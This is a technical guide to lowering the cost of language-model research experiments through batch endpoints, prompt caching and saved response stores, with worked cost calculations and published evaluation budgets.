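# Cutting the cost of LLM experiments with batch APIs, prompt caching and local inference

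## What does an LLM experiment cost, and where does the money go?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. Most researchers who study the strongest models use them remotely, through a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that provides an API, an interface that lets one program call another. They pay for the amount of text the model takes in and generates. Safety researchers do this on a large scale. An evaluation may put thousands of questions to a model to measure how often it lies or helps with a harmful request. An agent experiment records what a model does over many steps with tools such as a command line.

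Cost limits how many samples, models and conditions a team can test. Tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build as they grow, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers have three main ways to run the same experiment for less. The first is a batch endpoint, which takes many requests at once and returns the answers later at a discount. The second is prompt caching, where the provider reuses its work on text it has already processed and charges less for that text. The third is to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on owned or rented hardware. The open-source program vLLM can serve such a model to many requests at once. How much each method saves depends on what makes up the bill.

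### Tokens and prices

Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts one token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a 500-token answer is about 375 words. The exact count varies with the language and the kind of text.

Providers charge one price for input tokens (the text a researcher sends) and a higher price for output tokens (the text the model generates). On 5 December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Both worked examples below use these prices. This one-to-five ratio is common. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

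It is easy to leave reasoning tokens and the text that software adds to prompts out of a cost estimate. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill the reasoning as output even where the researcher sees only the answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, reports that Google's output charge for Gemini includes thinking tokens and that OpenAI's output count for its Terra model includes reasoning. Software can add thousands more tokens to the prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens every session with about 4,100 tokens of general instructions and 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

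### The two stages of a model call

Input and output tokens are priced differently because a model processes them differently. In the first stage, called prefill, the GPU (the type of chip that runs most LLMs) can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

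Decode uses the GPU inefficiently. The GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates, and with a single request it uses them only once per fetch. Its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Reasoning tokens are generated the same way as the answer, so it makes sense to charge the same for them. Hardware explains only part of the gap between input and output prices, and the rest is presumably commercial choice. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated from GPU utilisation that input should cost about a third as much as output, while *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found output priced at five to six times input across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

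During prefill, each layer of the model also turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model needs again later. To generate a new token, the model compares that token's position with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine which of them matter, then uses their values. Recomputing all the keys and values for each new token would be very wasteful, so the serving software keeps them in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache. Each decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry to it.

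Prompt caching is possible because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical whatever follows, so the provider could compute them once and use them twice. Changing the first line of a prompt, however, alters the keys and values for everything after it.

Keeping the cache takes a lot of memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

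2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and KV heads are the parallel sets of them within a layer. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. That makes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, half the memory of an 80 GB H100 GPU. Serving software traditionally freed this memory as soon as a request ended. A provider that holds on to it for a later request gives up space that other customers could use.

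### Example A: a single-turn evaluation

Suppose a team asks Claude Opus 5.5 10,000 questions, each in a separate call. Every call contains the same 2,000-token prompt (instructions, a scoring scheme and a few examples) plus a 500-token question, and the model generates 500 tokens in response.

- Input: 10,000 × (2,000 + 500) = 25 million tokens, at $4 per million = $100
- Output: 10,000 × 500 = 5 million tokens, at $20 per million = $100
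- Total: $200, or two cents a question

Of the $100 for input, $80 pays for sending the same 2,000 tokens repeatedly. The output half of the bill is harder to predict because it depends on how much the model reasons. If the model generated 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, output would rise to 25 million tokens and cost $500, bringing the evaluation's total to $600. A trial with a few dozen questions is enough to detect high reasoning use before the full run.

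### Example B: an agent run

An agent run is a chain of model calls. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file. The harness, the program around the model, carries it out and sends the result back in the next call. Model calls are stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness includes it in the prompt. Each call therefore contains the entire history so far, and the researcher pays for that history again.

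Let the first prompt have P tokens, and let each call add d tokens to the history (the model's own output plus the result of its action). The input of call k is then P + (k − 1)d tokens. Summed over n calls, this gives

total input = nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

Example B has n = 50 calls, P = 5,000 and d = 2,000, of which 500 tokens are model output. The input comes to 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million tokens, or $10.80. The output is 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, or $0.50. One run costs $11.30, and 100 runs cost $1,130.

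Almost all of the input is repetition. The last prompt is 103,000 tokens long and includes everything sent earlier in the run, so only 103,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens were new when the harness sent them. Resending the other 2.6 million cost $10.39, which is 92% of the bill. The model's output also costs more to resend than to generate. The 500 tokens from the first call cost one cent as output and then almost ten cents as input to the next 49 calls.

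The second term of the formula contains n², so for long runs the cost grows with the square of the number of calls:

| Calls in the run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.725 million | 12,500 | $3.15 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | 25,000 | $11.30 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | 50,000 | $42.60 |
| 200 | 40.8 million | 100,000 | $165.20 |

Twice as many calls cost nearly four times as much. The longest runs cost even more on some models, which charge higher rates for long prompts. Anthropic charges the same rate for Opus 5.5 prompts of up to a million tokens, but its price for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 rises fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Park and colleagues note that two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models double their input price and raise their output price by half above 272,000 input tokens. The 200-call run passes that point about two thirds of the way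 through.

In short runs the first term, nP, is larger. The two terms are equal at n = 1 + 2P/d, which is six calls in example B but about 14 for an agent that starts with Claude Code's 12,800 tokens. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, studied Claude Code sessions that averaged about ten requests and attributed roughly 75% of the cost to the opening instructions and tool descriptions. Choosing a minimal harness can therefore save money on many short agent runs. On 100 coding and terminal tasks, Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex easily reached twice the cost of minimal harnesses, with little difference in accuracy.

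Example B is simplified, but its proportions are realistic. Its input-to-output ratio is 108 to 1, and *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites ratios near 100 to 1 for agents in commercial use. Park and colleagues examined two public collections of real coding sessions, which averaged 84 steps and 99,000 tokens in one and 87 steps and 140,000 tokens in the other. Benchmark tasks were shorter, mostly between 10 and 70 steps. In the longest sessions they examined, re-sent history was also the largest item, at up to 73% of the cost even after the provider's caching discount.

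Variation in run length also raises the mean cost, even if the mean length stays the same. If half the runs in example B stopped after 25 calls and half went on to 75, the mean would still be 50 calls, but the mean cost would rise from $11.30 to $13.80. Estimates of the variation differ widely. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by a factor of 30 in tokens, but its own reruns of identical coding tasks had a spread of only 1.34. It is safer to run a small pilot on a mix of tasks and budget its mean cost per run, including the runs that went on too long, multiplied by the number of planned runs.

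### What published evaluations have cost

Petri is an automated tool for safety audits. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment while the target model responds. A judge model then scores the transcript for misconduct. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and limited each audit to 30 auditor turns. Not counting the judge, an ordinary audit cost $0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, $1.44 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $1.53 with GPT-5.5.

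Those are small sums, but the experiments in the paper cost about $200,000, and earlier trials that the paper leaves out cost at least another $32,000. The team was testing a method that makes audits look more like real use by having models draft, criticise and compare several versions of each auditor action. This raised the cost to between $19 and $34 per audit, even after correcting for a caching mistake in the team's code. Generating the 1,787 audits for the main comparison cost $27,100. Having models compare the transcripts with real conversations cost another $17,900, so a budget that covers only the model under test can fall well short. To save money, the team ran some experiments on a random 50 of its 149 scenarios.

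Smaller projects can also cost thousands of dollars. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agents that work together, cost $7,973.81 to develop and test, and all but $294 of that went to model providers. One run of 50 coding samples, with GPT-5.4 as the agent and the small GPT-5 Nano as its monitor, cost $40.76.

The best-documented cost for capability benchmarks comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). A single pass of nine models over nine benchmarks took 21,730 agent runs and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Agents often fail a task they solved the time before, so a reliable score needs repeated passes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight passes would have cost about $320,000.

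Long tasks cost even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models attempt a simulated attack on a company network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the ten runs it makes per model cost about $850. At Opus 5.5's full input price, 100 million tokens would cost at least $400, which suggests that most of AISI's tokens were cached history. A lower limit would miss results. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

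### Which part of the bill each method reduces

The two worked examples divide very differently:

| Part of the bill | Example A, 10,000 questions | Example B, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | $80 | $1,039 |
| New input | $20 | $41 |
| Output | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $200 | $1,130 |

A batch endpoint halves the price of all three parts. It suits example A, where the questions are independent, but not example B, where each call needs the previous call's result. Prompt caching lowers only the cost of repeated input, which is 40% of the bill in example A and 92% in example B. Self-hosting an open-weight model replaces the entire per-token bill with a charge for GPU time, so the saving depends on how many tokens the GPU processes per hour.

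## When does a batch endpoint halve the bill?

A batch endpoint halves the whole bill if no request depends on the answer to another and the results can wait up to a day. Example A meets both conditions. Its input and output each cost $50 instead of $100, so the total falls from $200 to $100. The discount also covers reasoning tokens, so the version with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question falls from $600 to $300. A team that keeps its $200 budget can ask 20,000 questions instead of 10,000, which narrows the margin of error by about 29%.

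### Running a batch job

The researcher writes a file with one request per line. Each line contains the settings of a synchronous call (an ordinary request that the API answers at once) and a unique ID, such as q0412-s3 for the third sample of question 412. In OpenAI's *Batch API* guide, the researcher then uploads the file, starts the batch and receives a batch ID. A script uses that ID to poll the batch (check its status at intervals) and, when the batch is complete, downloads a file with one line per answer.

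The answers may come back in a different order, so the script has to match them to the questions by ID. Matching by position could score answers against the wrong questions without raising an error. OpenAI puts failed and expired requests in a separate error file, and the last step is to resubmit them as a new batch.

Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide describes nearly the same procedure, except that the researcher sends the list of requests directly instead of uploading a file first. IDs can have up to 64 characters and may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so an ID with a dot in it would fail. The limits differ more:

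| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 50% | 50% |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Requests per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Size of a batch | 200 MB | 256 MB |
| Models per batch | one | several |
| Results available for | 30 days by default | 29 days |

At four characters per token, prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens at OpenAI or 640 at Anthropic reach the limit on a batch's total size before the limit on its number of requests. Each request in example A takes up about 10 KB at that ratio, so a batch holds about 20,000 of them at OpenAI and about 25,600 at Anthropic. The whole evaluation takes up about 100 MB and fits into one batch at either company.

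OpenAI also limits how many prompt tokens an account can have queued for each model. Example A needs a limit of at least 25 million, so a team with a lower limit has to submit it in parts. Batches do not count towards the limits on synchronous calls, so a large evaluation can run without slowing down colleagues who share the account.

### How long a batch takes

Anthropic reports that most batches finish within an hour. OpenAI says only that batches often finish before the 24-hour limit. Neither statement is a guarantee. Anthropic warns that high demand or a large volume of requests can slow processing, and more requests may then expire. It also releases results only when every request has finished or 24 hours have passed, so one slow request can delay the results of 9,999 finished ones. If a team splits example A into ten batches of 1,000, it can start reading results sooner. Both companies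 record when a batch started and ended, so a team can measure its own turnaround times before relying on the one-hour figure.

When a batch reaches the time limit, OpenAI cancels the remaining requests, returns the finished answers and charges for those, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. An expired batch therefore delays the experiment but wastes little money. It can still distort the results if the team analyses only the answers that arrived. Questions that trigger long reasoning are often the hardest, and they may be more likely to expire because they take longer to answer.

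Outages can also leave requests unprocessed. Mark G. (2026), in *Responses API background mode*, confirmed on OpenAI's developer forum that a September 2026 outage affected both the company's Batch API and its Responses API, the usual interface for synchronous calls. Some requests stayed in the queue and never ran, and Mark G. advised users to resubmit them. A polling script needs its own deadline, or it may wait forever for the status to change.

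### Agents in batches

An agent's calls depend on one another, so each needs its own batch. At an hour per batch, the 50 calls in example B take 50 hours, or about two days. If every batch took the full 24 hours, the run would take 50 days. Batching would cut the cost of the run from $11.30 to $5.65.

Running many agents in step lets them share the wait for each batch. The harness starts all 100 runs of example B together and puts the first call of each into one batch. When the answers arrive, it carries out the 100 actions, adds each result to the history of its run and submits the second calls as the next batch. All 100 runs are complete after 50 rounds. This takes two days, the same as a single batched run, and costs $565 instead of $1,130.

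However, the slowest request in each round holds up all 100 agents. The harness also has to keep 100 test environments alive for two days, or save and restore them, and anything in them that depends on real time, such as a login session, may expire between steps. Debugging is slow, because a fault at call 30 shows up only after more than a day. For long agent runs, prompt caching usually saves more than batching and adds no delay.

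Batches are a much better fit for scoring the transcripts after the runs. A judge model can score each transcript independently, so the scoring needs only one batch. In the study of audit realism by Ahlqvist and colleagues, comparing transcripts with real conversations cost $17,900. If the team paid the synchronous price, a batch endpoint would have saved it almost $9,000.

### Smaller discounts for shorter waits

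OpenAI offers background requests as an option between synchronous calls and batches. A background request is a single call, with no file to prepare. It returns an ID, and the program polls until the answer is ready, according to OpenAI's guide to background mode. In OpenAI's price list from late 2026, these requests cost 30% less than the standard price with a 2-hour completion window and 40% less with an 8-hour window. The discounts apply only to the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6.2, the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6.1 Terra.

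The table applies these prices to example A with GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives the time for 50 dependent calls if each took its full window.

| Method | Completion window | Cost of example A | 50 dependent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous calls | none | $400 | no added wait |
| Background requests | 2 hours | $280 | about 4 days |
| Background requests | 8 hours | $240 | about 17 days |
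| Batch endpoint | 24 hours | $200 | 50 days |

For a single-turn evaluation, the 8-hour window looks like a good compromise. It costs $40 more than a batch, and a job submitted in the morning should be ready the same day. But OpenAI restricts the discounts to "eligible" background requests, and its guide to background mode does not cover the two windows, so a team should check the bill for a small trial before starting a large run. Background requests also take longer to start generating than synchronous ones. A reply in *"Background" requests latency*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, called this a known tradeoff and gave no date for a fix.

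Flex processing is better suited to agents because the researcher doesn't have to submit a batch for every step. The researcher changes one setting in an ordinary call, pays the batch price and gets the answer more slowly. OpenAI warns that Flex calls are more likely to time out, and its sample code raises the time limit from 10 minutes to 15. When capacity runs short, the API returns an error, which OpenAI does not charge for. The program can wait and try again, or resend the call at the standard price.

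OpenAI is winding Flex down. It still works with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI will not add it to new models. The company has not announced a retirement date, so a study that will run for months should not depend on Flex. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and offers a preview of Flex there at the same 50% discount, according to Microsoft's *Use Flex processing with Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models (preview)* (2026).

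### Errors, overspending and sensitive material

A mistake in the settings can waste a whole day, because Anthropic checks each request's parameters only during processing and reports errors only after the entire batch has ended. If all 10,000 requests in example A share a misspelled setting, the team may wait hours to learn that every request failed. Anthropic recommends testing the request as a synchronous call first, which would cost about two cents here.

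Nobody watches a batch as it runs, so overspending is also harder to notice. Anthropic warns that batches can slightly exceed a team's spending limit because the system processes many requests at once. OpenAI introduced hard monthly limits in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and API requests fail once spending reaches the limit. Capping the output tokens per request gives tighter control. With a cap of 1,000, the output in example A cannot cost more than $100 at batch prices, however much the model reasons. But if the cap is too low, the model may use all its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer, so it makes sense to set the cap after a small trial.

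Sensitive test material needs more care in batches, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI extends zero data retention agreements to them. Under these agreements, which some organisations have, the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic keeps batch results available for 29 days, and anyone with an API key for the same workspace can view them. OpenAI lets organisations with such an agreement create batches, but retains the input files, answers and errors under its normal policies. Researchers can set OpenAI's output and error files to expire after as little as one hour.

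Data retention matters for questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for benchmark questions that a team wants to keep secret. Synchronous calls may then be worth their full price. OpenAI retains less data from background requests than from batches. For projects with zero data retention, it stores the response to a background request for only about ten minutes, so the polling script must collect it within that time.

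### Saving answers in a response store

A team can avoid paying twice for the same request by keeping a response store, which is its own saved copy of every model answer. Before each call, the script checks the store for an answer to the same request and sends the request only if there is none. With prompt caching, by contrast, the model still generates a new answer every time.

The script finds saved answers by a key, which it computes from everything that could affect the answer:

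key = hash(model, full prompt, settings, sample number)

The settings include the reasoning effort, the available tools and the maximum output length. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is, for practical purposes, unique to that text. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 letters and digits, which is the maximum length Anthropic allows for a request ID, so the same code can be both the key in the store and the ID in the batch.

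With a store, a batch that partly expires is easy to resume. Suppose 9,200 of the 10,000 answers in example A arrive before the time limit. The team has paid $92 for them and runs the same script again. The script finds the saved answers and submits the other 800 requests in a new batch, which costs another $8. If the team later corrects a mistake in its scoring code, it can rescore all 10,000 answers without paying for them again. The script should save only complete answers, since a saved error message would be reused on every rerun.

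Agent runs benefit less. If even one character in a tool's output changes, for example in a timestamp, the change stays in the history and gives every later call a new cache key, so a rerun is free only up to that point.

Leaving the sample number out of the key is a serious mistake. Researchers often ask the same question several times because a model may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Without the sample number, these requests all have the same key, so the script gets one answer and returns copies of it as the other samples.

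Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, and a team draws five samples per request to see whether it ever complies. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one compliance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With five copies of one answer, the chance is only 30%, so the model looks far safer than it is. A team that counts 10,000 answers, each copied five times, as 50,000 independent samples will also report a margin of error less than half its true size.

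Saved answers can also go out of date when a provider changes a model without changing its name. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and its *Changelog* advised users to rerun affected evaluations. A response store would have kept returning the faulty answers. Names such as chat-latest, which OpenAI regularly points to a newer model, cause the same problem. Requesting a fixed model version is safer where one exists, and saving the date with each answer lets the team delete answers saved before a change.

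Researchers do not have to build all this themselves. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, has a batch mode that collects model calls from many samples and sends them to the provider's batch endpoint. This lets agents that run at the same time share batches without a special harness. Inspect also has an optional response store, which it calls a cache, that the researcher has to switch on. The store's key includes the repetition number, which Inspect calls the "epoch", so repeated samples stay separate unless the researcher turns that setting off.

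## How much does prompt caching save on agents and repeated prompts?

Prompt caching cuts the cost of one run in example B from $11.30 to $1.53. The cost of example A falls only from $200 to $124, because half of its bill is for output, which caching does not make cheaper. Both savings require the repeated text to come first in the prompt and stay exactly the same. A badly placed setting can make an experiment more expensive than running it without caching.

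### How the provider recognises repeated text

A prompt's prefix is the opening text that stays the same from one request to the next. On the first request with a given prefix, the provider stores the prefix's KV cache (a cache write) and charges more than the normal input price for the prefix. Later requests that begin with the same prefix reuse the stored cache (a cache read), and the prefix then costs a small fraction of the normal input price. The text after the prefix costs the same as usual.

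A breakpoint marks the end of the prefix in a request. Anthropic computes a hash of everything up to the breakpoint and looks for a stored entry with the same hash. If it finds none, it steps back through the prompt one block at a time (a block is a message or part of one) and checks up to 20 positions. It can find only entries that earlier requests stored at their own breakpoints, so a shared opening of 2,000 tokens doesn't help if neither prompt had a breakpoint there.

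Breakpoint placement matters for single-turn evaluations. Anthropic's automatic mode puts the breakpoint at the end of the prompt, which in example A is after the question. Every request then stores 2,500 tokens that no other request can match, and the evaluation costs $225 instead of $200. Placing the breakpoint after the 2,000 shared tokens avoids this. OpenAI caches prompts by default, and on GPT-5.6 and later models the default mode has the same problem. With GPT-6.2 Astra, example A would cost $450 instead of $400. The researcher can avoid the extra cost by switching to explicit mode and marking the end of the shared text.

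Prefixes below a minimum length cannot be cached. The minimum is 512 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic returns no error when a prefix is too short. Lengthening a short prefix can therefore reduce the cost. Sending a 500-token scoring scheme to GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 times costs $40. If the team adds labelled examples until the prefix reaches OpenAI's minimum of 1,024 tokens, the cost falls to about $4. The extra examples may change the model's answers, so the team should add them before the pilot.

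Stored entries also expire. The table shows the terms in late 2026, with prices as multiples of the normal input price:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) |
|---|---|---|
| Default lifetime | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Write price | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| Longer lifetime | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Write price | 2× | 2.5× |
| Read price | 0.025× to 0.1× | 0.05× to 0.1× |
| Minimum prefix | 512 to 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

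Cached input is now 95% cheaper to read than regular input on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.5% cheaper on Claude Fable 5.2. The discount is still 90% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Many cost estimates assume 90%, which Anthropic advertised as the maximum saving at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that figure is out of date for many newer models.

### When caching pays for itself

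Let w be the write price and r the read price, both as multiples of the normal input price. Without caching, using a prefix N times costs N units. With caching, it costs one write and N − 1 reads, or w + (N − 1)r. Caching is cheaper when

N > (w − r) / (1 − r)

With Opus 5.5, reading a token from the cache costs 0.05 times the normal input price (r = 0.05). Caching breaks even at 1.26 uses with a 5-minute write and 2.05 uses with a 1-hour write, so it saves money from the second use with the former and the third with the latter. OpenAI's 12-hour write also saves money from the third use.

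This rule assumes that every use after the first is a hit. In practice some requests miss, and a miss costs more than ordinary input because the request writes the prefix again. Let the hit rate h be the share of prefix tokens that the provider charges as reads. The average price per prefix token is then hr + (1 − h)w, which is below the normal price when

h > (w − 1) / (w − r)

At r = 0.05, the hit rate has to exceed 21% for 5-minute writes, 51% for 1-hour writes and 61% for OpenAI's 12-hour writes.

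### Example B with caching

An agent run is an ideal case for caching because each prompt contains the whole of the previous one. Each call reads the old history from the cache and writes only the new part. At Anthropic's December 2026 prices for Opus 5.5, one run costs:

- Writes: 103,000 tokens at $5 per million = $0.515
- Reads: 2.597 million tokens at $0.20 per million = $0.519
- Output: 25,000 tokens at $20 per million = $0.500
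- Total: $1.534

A hundred runs cost $153, compared with $1,130 at full price and $565 in batches without cache hits. Longer runs save more. A 200-call run falls from $165.20 to $12.09. The cost of a run still grows faster than the number of calls, but re-sent history costs a twentieth as much as before.

The calculation assumes that each call starts within five minutes of the start of the previous one. Anthropic counts a cache entry's lifetime from the start of the request, so if the model takes four minutes to respond, the harness has about one minute to run the action and send the next call. An agent that compiles a large program or trains a small model will often exceed that. If the entry expired before every call, the run would cost $14.00, more than it would without caching.

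One-hour cache writes add 31 cents to the run, bringing it to $1.84. That is worth paying for an agent with slow tools, because a single cache expiry at call 32 or later costs more. OpenAI's default cache lifetime of 30 minutes is long enough for most tools.

The read price also changes how models compare. This table applies list prices from late 2026 to example B, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens:

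| Model | Read price | One run, no caching | One run, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05× | $11.30 | $1.53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025× | $22.60 | $2.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.05× | $22.60 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1× | $28.25 | $5.13 |

Fable 5.2 normally costs twice as much as Opus 5.5. But cached tokens cost $0.20 per million on both, so the cached run is only 66% more expensive on Fable 5.2.

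Caching also makes it cheap to study one decision in detail. Suppose an agent does something alarming at call 40, and the team wants to know how often it would do the same thing from that point. The prompt for that call has 83,000 tokens. Sending it 100 times costs $33.20 in input tokens without caching, but about $2.06 with one cache write and 99 cache reads.

### Example A, and caching inside a batch

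Example A costs less with a batch endpoint ($100) than with caching ($124). The two discounts can be combined, because both companies also halve their cache prices for batch requests. With both discounts, example A would cost $62 if every request hit the cache.

Hits in a batch are not guaranteed, because the provider processes requests in parallel and in any order. Anthropic reports typical hit rates between 30% and 98%, a range that includes both a good saving and a loss. The table shows example A in a batch, where the price without caching is $100:

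| Hit rate | 5-minute writes | 1-hour writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $110 | $140 |
| 30% | $96 | $117 |
| 50% | $86 | $101 |
| 98% | $63 | $64 |

Cache writes with a 5-minute lifetime cost less than 1-hour writes at any given hit rate, but they make hits less likely because batches often take between five minutes and an hour. Anthropic therefore recommends first sending a batch with a single request that writes the shared prefix with a 1-hour lifetime, then sending the remaining requests in a second batch as soon as the first is complete.

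It makes sense to test this on a few hundred questions before the full run. OpenAI reports the number of cached tokens for each batch, and Anthropic's results give it for each request. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists no cache prices for batches on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, so teams that use Claude there may not be able to use caching in batches.

### Arranging prompts for judges and agents

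A prompt for a judge model should start with whatever stays the same:

1. The scoring rubric
2. Labelled examples of good and bad transcripts
3. The breakpoint
4. The transcript to score

Caching reuses only the text that prompts share from the first line, so the shared part should come first. If a judge scores many transcripts with the same instructions, the instructions should come before the transcript, but if it scores one long transcript on several criteria in separate calls, the transcript should come first. Scoring a 50,000-token transcript on five criteria costs $1.00 in transcript input without caching and $0.29 with the transcript cached. Reordering a prompt can change the scores, so a team should settle the order before it starts collecting data.

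In OpenAI's API, a reusable rubric should go in the first developer message rather than in the separate field for instructions. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI places the contents of that field after the rest of the input and charges the full price for them on every request.

The main rule for agents is to add to the history and never edit it, as Claude Code does. Anything that changes, such as the current time or the remaining budget, belongs in the newest message. On Claude models, an agent that adds 20 or more blocks in one step may also need a second cache breakpoint, because the previous cache entry can fall outside the 20 positions that Anthropic checks. Consecutive tool calls count as one position.

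OpenAI gives two illustrative hit rates from real deployments, about 70% for a judge and over 90% for an agent. Other applications may do better or worse. OpenAI calculates the hit rate by dividing cached tokens by all input tokens, including text that is new in every request. By that measure, example A cannot exceed 80%, and example B reaches 96%. A rate of 70% may therefore be close to the maximum for a judge that reads long transcripts.

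### What breaks the cache

Many causes of cache misses are ordinary features of an experiment:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A timestamp or random ID early in the prompt | Move it to the last message |
| Few-shot examples (worked examples in the prompt) shuffled for every question | Use a few fixed orders, and run the questions for each order together |
| Tools added, removed, edited or reordered | Send the same list in the same order |
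| Changed reasoning effort | Keep it constant within a run, and finish one level before starting the next |
| Summarised or shortened history | Summarise rarely |
| Parallel requests sent before the first response has begun | Send one request, wait for its response to begin, then send the rest |

Evaluation software usually sends many requests at once, which can lose the savings from caching because a cache entry becomes available only when the first response begins. Suppose a team has 100 questions for Opus 5.5 about a 100,000-token document. If it sends them all together, every request may write the document to the cache, which costs $50 in total. If it waits for the first response to begin before sending the rest, the total is $2.48. Both companies also offer a way to load a prefix into the cache without generating an answer.

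Because cached reads are cheap, summarising the history of a long run is often no longer an obvious way to save money. Replacing 80,000 tokens of history with a 5,000-token summary costs about 14 cents on Opus 5.5, mostly for generating the summary. Each later call costs 1.5 cents less, so the summary takes about nine calls to pay for itself. Without caching, it would save 30 cents per call and pay for itself at once. Summaries are still necessary when a run would otherwise exceed the model's maximum prompt length.

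Caching can also fail because of a bug in software that the researcher did not write. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a bug in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many providers. For six days in July 2026, it broke caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. Among customers who reported the problem, cache hit rates fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so the problem was visible only in the usage figures and the bill.

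### Reading the usage fields

Every response includes token counts that show whether caching worked. The two companies use the name `input_tokens` for different things. At Anthropic it leaves out cached tokens, while at OpenAI it includes them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_tokens` |
| Writes | `cache_creation_input_tokens` | `cache_write_tokens` |
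| Ordinary input | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens` minus reads and writes |

In either case, the cost of the input is

input price × (ordinary input + r × reads + w × writes)

The last call of example B should show 101,000 tokens read from the cache, 2,000 written to it and almost no ordinary input. For this call, a script that counts only `input_tokens` would report a cost of nearly zero with Anthropic's API. With OpenAI's, it would count all 103,000 tokens at full price.

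If the second call shows zero cache reads, the prefix has changed, has expired or is shorter than the minimum length. Both companies offer free tools that compare a request with an earlier one. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* reports whether the model, system prompt, tools or message history changed. The researcher has to turn it on for both requests. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* covers more settings, including reasoning effort and the required output format. Each tool reports one cause at a time, so the researcher should repeat the comparison after every fix.

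### Effects on answers, privacy and rate limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that caching does not affect how the model generates its output, and Anthropic describes the response as identical to an uncached one. OpenAI adds that identical requests may still produce different answers, so a team can draw many samples from a cached prompt.

Caching is also less of a concern than batching for sensitive test material. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares caches between organisations. Anthropic holds the stored results only in memory and allows caching under zero data retention agreements. OpenAI may keep them encrypted for up to 24 hours.

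Rate limits cap the number of tokens an account can use per minute. Anthropic counts cache writes towards the input limit but not cache reads, according to its *Rate limits*, whereas OpenAI counts cached tokens in full. The difference is large for agents. A hundred runs of example B contain 270 million input tokens. Without caching, they would take at least 135 minutes at 2 million tokens per minute, the lowest standard limit Anthropic lists for Opus 5.5. With caching, only 10.3 million of those tokens count towards the limit, or about five minutes' worth.

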